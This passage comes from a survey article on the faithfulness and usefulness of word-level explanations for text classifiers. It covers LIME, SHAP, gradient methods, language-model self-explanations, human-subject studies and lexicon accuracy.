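|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 3% | 4% | 33% | 30% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 80% | 94% | 36% | 46% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 82% | 89% | 44% | 58% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 65% | 81% | 33% | 41% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 92% | 82% | 43% | 60% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 94% | 83% | 54% | 60% |

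Model size made the biggest difference. Each doubling was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the share of flipped labels, although there was little further gain between 32 and 72 billion parameters. This is encouraging for stated reasons, since the larger models could usually produce a change that reversed their own decision. All ten models date from 2024 and are well behind the best models of 2026.

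When the two largest Qwen models in the table listed the words first, their edits became more plausible but less faithful. More of the edits fell on the evidence that people had marked, but fewer flipped the label. Kalyvas and colleagues write that the word list lowers faithfulness, but their detailed results are more mixed. Averaged over all ten models and both tasks, 62% of labels flipped without the list and 63% with it. The highest rate, 65%, came from the version that kept the original label in the conversation while the model wrote its edit. The results show that more human-looking edits are not reliably more faithful.

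A model can also pass the test without any special knowledge of its own calculation. In the paper's example, a model changes the description of a film from "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Almost any sentiment classifier would change its label after that edit. The edit also replaces every opinion in the sentence, so it does not show which of them mattered. One could learn more by checking whether a model's own edits flip its labels more often than another model's edits do, but Kalyvas and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

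*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, by contrast, calls such self-generated explanations unreliable. The two papers could both be right, because changing every opinion word will usually flip a label, but locating the boundary requires knowing the smallest change that would flip it.

Another approach compares the stated reasons with an outside source of evidence. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) uses transparent linear classifiers to find the words in a text that count for or against a label, and checks language models' explanations against them. The explanations of correct and incorrect labels differed systematically, so the check might help find mistakes. But it shows only that the cited evidence is in the text, and the language model may have used something else to choose the label.

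Researchers have also tried to train models to give better reasons. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses an attribution method to estimate which word most influenced a label, then trains the model to produce one-word explanations built from these estimates. The paper describes its training examples as more faithful than the model's original explanations, but not as fully faithful, since nobody has fully faithful explanations to train on. A model trained this way learns to repeat the attribution method's answers, including any wrong ones.

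## How faithful the explanations are: tests and theoretical limits

LIME, SHAP, gradients and attention weights often give different lists of words for the same classifier and text. Researchers have devised several measures of how faithful each list is, but these measures can conflict. They have also trained classifiers for which they know the correct list in advance. A theorem limits what anyone can infer from SHAP or integrated gradients, though some summaries overstate its scope.

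### How much the methods disagree

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four explanations of how a BERT classifier labelled a sentence about a film. The size of the gradient gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word, LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names could not tell from these scores whether it did.

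In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how much the explanations from LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods differ on several kinds of data. For text, they used a recurrent network that sorts news sentences by topic, and compared each method's 11 top-ranked words, a quarter of the average sentence. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of these words had the same rank in both lists.

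This is a demanding test, because one extra word at the top of a list moves all the others down. The lists have more in common if order is ignored. The plain gradient and gradient times input, which are closely related, shared 61% of their top words. Two random rankings of 44 words would share 25% of their top words on average, and about 2% of the words would have the same rank. The methods therefore agree more than chance, but far less than a user would hope. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until the explanations settled or used far more samples than usual.

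The methods disagreed less on a tabular dataset with seven features. The rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 on images divided into large patches. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement grows with the number of inputs and the complexity of the model.

Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had often come across disagreements between explanation methods at work. In 86% of the responses to a separate online study, people either settled a disagreement by an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to settle it.

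Disagreement between the lists doesn't prove that any of them is wrong, since each can be a correct answer to a different question. One has to decide what a list should predict before judging which is more faithful.

### Three measures of faithfulness

Two common measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a set of language tasks in which people have marked the evidence for each label. Let *s* be the probability of the label that the classifier chose, and let *R* be the words that an explanation ranks highest. Then

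comprehensiveness = *s*(whole text) − *s*(text without *R*)

sufficiency = *s*(whole text) − *s*(only *R*)

High comprehensiveness means that the classifier needed these words. Low sufficiency, despite the name, means that the words are nearly enough on their own.

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) introduces a third measure, infidelity, which tests the numbers as well as the ranking. When the tester deletes words, it is

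infidelity = average of [sum of the deleted words' attributions − (*s*(whole text) − *s*(text after the deletion))]²

The average covers whichever deletions the tester chooses, and a lower value is better.

In the earlier invented example, the classifier gives the review "Not great, leaks." a 0.95 probability of being negative. This falls to 0.60 without "not", 0.90 without "great" and 0.80 without "leaks". The probability is 0.60 for "not" alone and 0.85 for "leaks" alone. The table evaluates the earlier LIME and SHAP explanations, whose signs are reversed here so that positive numbers support the negative label. *R* is the top word, and the infidelity column averages over deleting each word in turn.

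| | "not" | "great" | "leaks" | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.416 | 0.057 | 0.324 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.012 |
| SHAP | 0.283 | −0.142 | 0.308 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.022 |

LIME's explanation scores better on comprehensiveness and infidelity, while SHAP's scores better on sufficiency. Deleting "not" lowers the classifier's confidence the most, but "leaks" alone supports the label better than "not" does.

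Even the infidelity result depends on which words are deleted. If the tester deletes all three words at once, the probability falls by 0.45. SHAP's values always add up to this difference, so their infidelity is zero. LIME's add up to 0.797, which gives an infidelity of 0.12. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* points out that many attribution methods minimise infidelity for some particular choice of changes to the input, so a method can score best because the test uses the changes that suit it.

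### Where the right answer is known

When a score is additive, the words' contributions have zero infidelity whichever deletions the tester chooses, because deleting words removes exactly their contributions from the score. In the linear classifier's log-odds for the kettle review, "not" contributes −0.8 and "broke" −1.9, so deleting both raises the log-odds by 2.7, from −0.6 to 2.1. If the tester also deletes each word separately, the contributions are the only list of numbers with zero infidelity.

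Comprehensiveness and sufficiency cannot conflict for such a score either. Comprehensiveness is the sum of the contributions in *R*, and sufficiency is the sum of all the others. The two add up to the same total for a given text, so choosing words that improve one also improves the other.

For most black-box classifiers, no list of word scores can predict the effect of every deletion exactly, which is what zero infidelity would require. In the example, deleting "not" lowers the probability by 0.35 and deleting "leaks" lowers it by 0.15, but deleting both lowers it by 0.90. Any list that fits the two single deletions adds them and predicts a drop of only 0.50. A tester can tell which of two lists has lower infidelity, but has no correct list to compare them with. labMT's average has the same problem.

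Zero infidelity also guarantees only that the list of contributions describes the score. In "My Great Dane sleeps on it", the contribution of −1 for "Dane" passes the test with zero infidelity, although the word doesn't indicate a complaint. Haufe and colleagues list a faithfulness measure and a deletion test for images among the procedures that give importance to variables like this, called suppressor variables.

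### Choosing a measure for a purpose

Shanklin and colleagues prove that the three measures can conflict by constructing a model with four inputs and an output of 20. They compare three explanations, with *R* as the two highest-ranked inputs:

| Attributions | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
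| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best by one measure. The explanation with zero infidelity gives exactly the effect of removing each input separately, but it is the worst by the other two measures. Removing the first input lowers the output by 12, but keeping only the first two inputs leaves an output of 1.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures test different claims. A list of words might mean that the label depended on those words, that those words alone would have produced it, or that removing them would change the score by certain amounts. The list does not specify which, so whoever picks a measure has to justify it by how readers will use the explanation.

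They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons given in these notices. Their procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in the log-odds of default among the factors, and names the factors with the largest shares.

Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values split the 4 equally between the first two factors, giving each 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's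 figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but create another. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not propose a replacement rule, but they argue that the reference should be an applicant close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the application fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a much more favourable profile.

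### Classifiers with planted shortcuts

A more direct test is to train a classifier so that the tester knows which words it relies on. This setup resembles real cases. Bastings and colleagues cite studies in which BERT classifiers made little use of the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "7 / 10".

They planted artificial shortcuts of this kind in film reviews, single sentences from reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They copied some of the texts, inserted made-up tokens at random places and set the labels according to one of three rules:

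- **Single token:** one token means a positive label and another a negative one.
- **Token in context:** these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

The altered copies made each dataset 20% larger. Bastings and colleagues then checked that the classifiers used the shortcuts. On new texts that each contained a shortcut, these classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate. Classifiers trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in these texts could have revealed the label.

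A faithful method should rank the planted tokens highest. The table shows the share of planted tokens each method found in IMDB film reviews when allowed to pick as many words as the rule uses.

| Method | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | Recurrent: single token | Recurrent: in context | Recurrent: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
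| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| LIME, 3,000 variants | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The simplest method, the size of the gradient, worked best for BERT. This is the length of the gradient vector for a token's embedding. It is always positive, so it doesn't show which label the word supports, but it found almost all the planted tokens. For the recurrent network, it found only about half of them when the rule involved more than one token, so a method that works for single-token rules may not work for rules with two.

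Small technical choices had large effects. When the program averaged the gradients in each token's list instead of measuring the list's length, BERT's share for a single token fell from 0.99 to about 0.4. To find both tokens of an ordered pair in the Wikipedia comments, a reader would have had to read, on average, the top 2 words in the ranking based on list length, but the top 72 in the ranking based on averages. For BERT, the integrated gradients in the table use a mask token as the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, their share for a single token was 0.59, the same as for gradient times input.

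Bastings and colleagues recommend using the size of the gradient to find simple combinations of words that determine a BERT classifier's label. Their evidence for this is strong, but it doesn't cover subtler influences, because every shortcut they planted determined the label completely. They trained each classifier only once and did not test SHAP. Even if both tokens of an ordered pair appear at the top of a list, the list does not show that their order matters.

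### Texts with nothing to find

The opposite test gives the classifier nothing to learn. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) generated 20-token texts and labelled them at random. One set mixed "table", "the" and full stops, another mixed full stops and commas, and a third had different punctuation marks in random order. They trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, ten times each on 8,000 texts from each set. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance on new texts.

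They then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest. If a method has no position bias, its top token should be equally likely to occur in each of the 20 positions. The table shows how far the actual distribution was from even, on a scale from 0 (perfectly even) to 1.

| Method | BERT: words and full stops | BERT: full stops and commas | BERT: mixed punctuation | ModernBERT: words and full stops | ModernBERT: full stops and commas | ModernBERT: mixed punctuation |
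|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| SHAP | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

The plain gradient had the strongest preferences in almost every case. For ModernBERT on the texts of full stops and commas, it very often picked the first token. Integrated gradients showed a weaker preference for position there, but picked full stops more often than commas. Averaged over the methods, preferences for particular tokens were weaker for BERT (0.05, 0.04 and 0.19 for the three sets) than for ModernBERT (0.15, 0.06 and 0.29). Preferences for position were at least as strong for BERT as for ModernBERT.

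These preferences may come from the classifier rather than from errors in the methods. A classifier that has learned nothing useful still computes an output from its tokens, and the first token may really affect that output more. Kamp and colleagues reply that if the classifier were the only source, all the methods would show the same preferences. The differences between methods are good evidence that the method matters, but they aren't conclusive, because methods that measure different things could give different results for the same quirk of the classifier.

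Sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method on the mixed punctuation, so they did not reveal the plain gradient's preferences. But Kamp and colleagues describe measuring the change in the probability of the true label, and the true labels were random. An increase for one text would tend to cancel a decrease for another, so measures calculated this way were unlikely to detect anything. Using the label the classifier chose would be a fairer test.

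Their second experiment used real sentences, and the classifiers recognised texts about causes and effects with F1 above 0.98. Each of these texts consisted of three causal sentences, and the data included all six possible orders, so a sentence that supplies the decisive word should come first, second and last equally often. For BERT, the top word was somewhat more often in the last sentence. For ModernBERT, the distance from an even distribution on these texts was 0.11 for SHAP and 0.01 for LIME. The preferences for certain positions were thus smaller when the texts contained a real signal, but they had not disappeared.

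### What SHAP and integrated gradients cannot reveal

Such experiments cover only particular models and texts. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a general result about attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and, with some technical exceptions, integrated gradients have both properties, while plain gradients and LIME do not.

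The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one input moves within a certain range around its present value. It has three conditions:

- The input varies continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof also works for inputs with more than a few distinct values.
- The baseline includes at least some values outside the range but within a wider interval of possible values around it.
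- The model could be any member of a rich family. Whatever the behaviour inside the range, the family must include models that combine it with any behaviour outside made up of two linear pieces.

The theorem applies to any rule that uses only the attributions to decide which of any two candidate behaviours inside the range a model has, such as rising or falling. It states that the rule's worst-case accuracy on rising models and its worst-case accuracy on falling models add up to at most 1. Tossing a coin without looking at the model gives a total of exactly 1.

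The proof works by changing the model outside the range of inputs the user asks about. Suppose there is one input with value 1, the baseline is 0, and the user asks about the range from 0.8 to 1.2. One model's output always equals the input. Another model's output rises from 0 to 1.2 as the input goes from 0 to 0.8, then falls, passing through 1 when the input is 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so SHAP and integrated gradients give the input an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in the input from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

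The theorem therefore shows that two common inferences are invalid without further assumptions. A positive attribution does not show that increasing the input would increase the output, and a zero attribution does not show that the output is insensitive to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made the second inference when it took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

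The theorem limits what a user can conclude from SHAP and integrated gradients, which both satisfy its two requirements. Sarpong and Commey summarise it inaccurately, as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement among methods is therefore unavoidable. The theorem also concerns the worst case over a whole family of models, so it does not rule out that SHAP is informative about the models people actually train.

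Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on neural networks for five tabular and three image datasets. They used each explanation method to infer whether raising an input would raise the network's output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but not on images. None of the tests used text.

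The theorem does not directly cover explanations that treat each word as present or absent, because each input then has only two values. It can apply to the numbers in a word's embedding, which vary continuously, but a small change to those numbers rarely produces the embedding of another word. The same two inferences can still fail for words, as the earlier Shapley values of "good" in "not good" and "very" in "not very good" show.

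Developers can also build a model to mislead these methods. Sarpong and Commey cite work in which researchers produced arbitrary attributions while hardly changing the model's predictions.

### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that other methods can answer such questions. For a small enough change in an input, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to it. For larger changes, the user can run the model on many altered inputs and look at the outputs, which works if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

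In one example, a user wants to know whether changing 10 inputs by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together.

Answering a specific question about words can take much less computation. To find out whether the label depends on "leaks", one can delete the word and run the classifier again. This gives an exact answer for that deletion without dividing the score among the words. Testing every combination of 10 suspicious words takes 1,024 runs, fewer than LIME's default of 5,000. Someone has to choose the 10 words first, but an attribution can help with that even if its numbers are unreliable.

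## What people can do with word-level explanations

Even a faithful list of word contributions may not help its readers. Researchers have tested what people learn from such lists by asking them to predict a model's output, change it, or notice when it is wrong. Explanations have helped people change a text classifier's output but have seldom helped them predict it.

### Predicting a text classifier

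A common way to test whether people understand a model is to ask them to predict its output on new inputs. The test needs careful design because people can pass it without understanding the model. If a sentiment classifier is usually right, anyone who can read a review will usually predict its label. Showing people an explanation of that same review can also reveal the label, since a list of mostly positive contributions implies a positive label.

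Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided both problems. They chose examples so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, and they never showed participants an explanation of the output they had to predict. The 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The tests on text used a neural network that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

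In one version, the students studied 16 labelled sentences and predicted the network's labels for new ones. They then studied the same 16 sentences with explanations and predicted the labels again. In the other version, they saw a sentence with its label and predicted the label of an altered sentence, first without an explanation of the original label and then with one.

Without explanations, the students predicted about 63% of the labels correctly. LIME raised this by 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −9 to +11. Four other kinds of explanation changed it by −1.9 to +3.8 points, none of them statistically significant. The intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate benefit. But the same tests did detect an 11-point gain from LIME on another task, where a model used personal records to predict whether someone earned over $50,000.

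One of the altered sentences shows how a list of words can mislead. The network labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events" negative. LIME's list for the first sentence included all three words that changed, but each had a weight below 0.04, while the constant was 0.91. A reader relying on these weights would have expected the label to stay positive. The list also left out the new words, such as "devoid". Only 7 of 13 students predicted the change after seeing an explanation from LIME or another method.

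The students gave LIME the highest average rating for text, 4.8 out of 7, for showing why the network gave its label. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people who rated an explanation highly made better predictions. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) found that people were 13% worse at predicting a detector's output after seeing LIME's explanations than before, yet they rated LIME the most useful of three methods.

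### Editing reviews to change the label

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) compared a linear classifier, logistic regression, with a black-box one, BERT, at detecting fake hotel reviews. Logistic regression was 87.8% accurate and BERT 89.8%. People are only about 60% accurate at this task, so participants had few reliable intuitions of their own.

The experiment had 173 participants, about 25 in each of seven groups, and took 90 minutes. For each review, people first guessed whether the model had labelled it genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident in its label and ideally switched labels. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", for instance, but could not alter what the review said about the stay. The model's confidence updated as they typed.

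In 20 practice reviews, most groups also saw highlights showing which words mattered to the model. A test review without highlights followed every two practice reviews. Two control groups saw no explanations but could still learn by trial and error. The table gives each group's averages.

| Model and explanation | Correct guesses | Labels flipped, practice | Labels flipped, test | Fall in confidence, practice | Fall in confidence, test |
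|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 8.2% | 15.0% | 8.0 | 5.9 |
| Linear, its own weights | 54.5% | 36.7% | 16.0% | 21.3 | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% | 10.2 | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 |
| BERT, weights of a linear imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 22.6 | 14.9 |
| BERT, the same weights and a word list | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% | 29.9 | 23.6 |

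None of the explanations significantly improved people's guesses, not even the linear model's exact weights. People always guessed before they saw the highlights, so the guesses measure what they had learned from earlier reviews. The result doesn't show whether they could have guessed better with the weights in front of them.

Showing people the linear model's weights more than quadrupled the share of labels they flipped, as one would expect, because the highlights showed them which words to change. Once the highlights were gone, the group flipped hardly more labels than the control group, but it lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 points, compared with 5.9 in the control group. Arora and colleagues call this difference statistically significant, but their detailed results give it a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero, so the evidence for a lasting benefit is weak.

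For BERT, LIME was no better than no explanation in any column, even though people used it. In the LIME group, 67% of the first substitutions replaced one of the 20% most highlighted words, a higher share than in any other group. But these edits lowered BERT's confidence less than edits to the words that the other methods highlighted. Integrated gradients helped during practice, but the benefit disappeared in the test.

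The explanations that worked best for BERT came from a separate linear surrogate model. Arora and colleagues had BERT label about 13,700 additional hotel reviews and trained the surrogate to reproduce the labels, which it did for 88% of those reviews. One group saw highlights based on the surrogate's weights, and another saw the highlights plus a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each label.

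The group with the list flipped 31.6% of labels in the test, compared with 12.4% for the control group. About one in five of the list group's edits used a listed word, even after the list was removed. The highlights alone also seemed to help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This does not prove that the surrogate describes BERT more faithfully than LIME or integrated gradients do. People saw the same list of 40 words with every review, 20 times in all, whereas highlights change from one review to the next. No group received a similar list compiled from LIME or integrated gradients, and the group that worked with the linear model had no such list either. The list may have helped mainly because it was short and easy to remember.

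### Why a readable sum is hard to predict

Arora and colleagues suggest that people may learn a few of a model's associations without knowing how all the words combine. Knowing those few is enough to edit a linear classifier's input, since each word has the same effect on the log-odds whatever the other words are.

People need the sum of all the word contributions to predict the label. Suppose someone knows only the five largest contributions to a review's log-odds, which add up to +0.5, and the review's 60 other words each contribute either +0.1 or −0.1. If the signs of these small contributions are random, their sum is typically about 0.1 × √60 ≈ 0.77 above or below zero. In about a quarter of such reviews, they would outweigh the five largest contributions and make the label negative.

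An experiment on apartment prices, not text, shows how much the number of terms matters. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked people to guess the prices a linear model would predict for New York apartments. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and only some people saw its weights. People who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed best, while those who saw all eight weights did worse than people who saw none.

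Anyone can look up a word in labMT and judge whether its score is reasonable, but reading all 10,222 entries at one per second would take nearly three hours, and nobody would remember them. A word shift graph picks out the entries that contribute most to the difference between two texts' scores. Readers learn why those two scores differ, but little about how the lexicon would score a third text.

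Lexicons based on human ratings may be easier to predict than trained classifiers with as many words. People largely agree on how happy words are, so a reader could predict most of labMT's scores, but would probably not expect a classifier to count "Chicago" as evidence of a fake review. This advantage is a reasonable guess, since none of these experiments included a lexicon.

### Noticing a model's mistakes

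Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether seeing a model's weights helps people correct its errors. Their model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however many bedrooms there were, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People saw the model's prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

In the first experiment, all 1,250 participants saw the same prediction for this apartment. People who could see the weights corrected it less than people who could not, although the weights showed where the error came from. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In a third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights made no significant difference.

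Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In a fourth experiment, they warned some participants about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again led to worse corrections among participants who weren't warned. Those who were warned corrected the price more, and the weights no longer made a significant difference.

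The researchers, who were looking for errors, had found the flaw by examining the weights and used it to choose the unusual apartments. The same weights distracted people who were trying to estimate a price. Users of a lexicon may face the same difficulty. Reagan and colleagues found "mar*" in MPQA because they were comparing lexicons and had reason to doubt one of the results.

These experiments show that reading a calculation, predicting its result, changing that result and noticing errors are separate abilities. People who saw the weights of the two-feature price model predicted its output well, but they were worse at correcting its mistakes than people who saw no weights. People could change the fake-review detector's labels when its weights were in view, but they did not learn to predict the labels. Visible weights therefore establish only that people can read a model's calculation,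 not that they can do the other three.

### More recent studies

In *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, Qu, Guo and Wang (2025) asked eight people to judge whether reviews of Chicago hotels were fake, with help from a logistic regression classifier. When the classifier's most predictive words were highlighted without comment, all eight were confused, and they tended to make up reasons that had no basis in the classifier. The weights were exact, so the confusion did not come from an unfaithful explanation. Qu and colleagues also studied product reviews, where people had similar trouble with the word "problems". In an earlier experiment that they cite, participants even invented reasons for words highlighted at random.

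The eight participants then saw the same words with short descriptions of the patterns behind them, for example that fake reviews often mention prominent place or brand names. A language model had proposed these descriptions from a list of 30 words. The participants now reasoned about how reviewers write, and most accepted some descriptions and rejected others. Qu, Guo and Wang also report a study of 220 people, in which those who had seen the descriptions became better at spotting fake reviews on their own than those who had seen only the words. The study measured what people learned about fake reviews, not how well they understood the classifier, and the descriptions may not accurately reflect how the classifier works.

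Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare two kinds of explanation for a fake-review detector. One highlighted words using relevance propagation, and the other used a language model to explain the label in sentences. People rated the sentences as more understandable, satisfying, trustworthy, persuasive and useful for making decisions. However, the researchers had interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews and instructed the language model to refer to the cues they described. The high ratings are therefore good evidence that the explanations were plausible, but not that people could predict the detector's labels or catch its errors.

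Experiments that measure performance have been less encouraging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich and Dhooghe (2026) found that explanations written by a language model did not make people's decisions meaningfully more accurate than the AI's prediction alone. The persuasiveness of the explanations made no meaningful difference.

In Hong and Roth's (2026) *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one. When they could also read GPT-4's stated reasons, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. One participant read that delivering mail is less dangerous than some other jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example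 of a persuasive detail that did not determine the model's answer.

These studies largely support the older finding that people like explanations more than they benefit from them. But they tested a linear classifier, people's opinions or explanations in sentences. None repeated Arora and colleagues' comparison using a newer classifier instead of BERT.

Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a language model had to predict another model's answers, and among explanations based on attributions, those that cited whole sentences helped it most. But *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that such stand-ins mostly classify the text themselves instead of predicting the other model's answers. On film reviews chosen so that the classifier was right half the time, their predictions matched the classifier's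 labels only 45% to 53% of the time. The language model that Hong and Roth used as a judge agreed with their human participants' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time.

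## Accuracy, and classifiers that add up concepts instead of words

A lexicon score is easier to explain than a neural classifier's output, but it is usually less accurate. The gap is wide for single sentences and matters less for large collections of text. Some newer classifiers are meant to combine the two approaches. A neural network processes the text, and the score is then a simple sum over phrases or concepts, so it doesn't show how much each word contributed.

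### Lexicons on reviews, sentences and large collections

Reagan and colleagues tested six lexicons on 2,000 film reviews, half of them positive, averaging 650 words each. They report F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of reviews a program labels positive that are positive. Recall is the share of positive reviews that the program finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

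If a program labels 50 reviews positive, 40 of them correctly, and misses another 40 positive reviews, its precision is 0.80, its recall is 0.50 and its F1 is 0.62. Researchers often calculate F1 for each category and take the average, which they call macro-F1.

Reagan and colleagues also combined several reviews of the same kind into one long text and recorded how much text each lexicon needed to reach 90% accuracy.

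| Lexicon | F1, single reviews | Reviews needed for 90% accuracy | Words needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OL | 0.71 | 7 | 4,550 |
| MPQA | 0.66 | 10 | 6,500 |
| labMT | 0.63 | 15 | 9,750 |
| LIWC | 0.53 | 10 | 6,500 |
| ANEW | 0.36 | 100 | 65,000 |
| WK | 0.34 | 25 | 16,250 |

A program that labelled all 2,000 reviews positive would have an F1 of 0.67 for the positive reviews and 0 for the negative ones, an average of 0.33. If the figures in the table are averages of this kind, ANEW and WK did hardly better. Yet WK needed only a quarter as much text as ANEW to reach 90%, so its scores differ between good and bad reviews. A badly placed cut-off may be the main reason for its low F1. MPQA came second, although its stem "mar*" had ruined its score for the wedding pages of the New York Times. A good result on one kind of text therefore doesn't show that a lexicon's entries are sound.

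On single sentences from the reviews, the average F1 was only 0.42. Even OL did worse than guessing, at 0.44, although that figure leaves out the quarter of the sentences that contain no OL word. The test was somewhat unfair, because it used the verdict of the whole review as the label for each sentence. As Reagan and colleagues note, a sentence need not match the verdict of its review. A favourable review of a thriller, for example, may well describe a murder. But the lexicons also averaged only 0.50 on a collection of labelled tweets.

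Longer texts help because many misreadings are random and partly cancel out. When a program averages *n* reviews, the random scatter in the result shrinks by a factor of √*n*, while the difference between positive and negative reviews stays the same. For labMT, this difference is small, with positive reviews averaging 5.99 and negative ones 5.82.

The combined texts were easier to separate than most real collections, because each was either all positive or all negative. If 60% of reviews are positive in one month and 50% in another, the months' labMT averages differ by only a tenth of 0.17, or 0.017. Separating the months as reliably as the combined texts takes about 100 times as many reviews, or 1,500 reviews (roughly a million words) per month. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all point the same way, such as those caused by the automatic "CRITICAL" messages in the pager study.

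### Comparisons with language models

*GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (Rathje, Mirea and colleagues, 2024) compared lexicons with three versions of OpenAI's GPT. People had rated 213 news headlines from 1 to 7 for sentiment and four emotions, and the researchers asked GPT for the same ratings. The lexicons were LIWC and one from Canada's National Research Council, with an added rule that reversed emotional words shortly after a negation. The table shows the rank correlations with the human ratings.

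| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Lexicons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Anger | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Fear | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Joy | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Sadness | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

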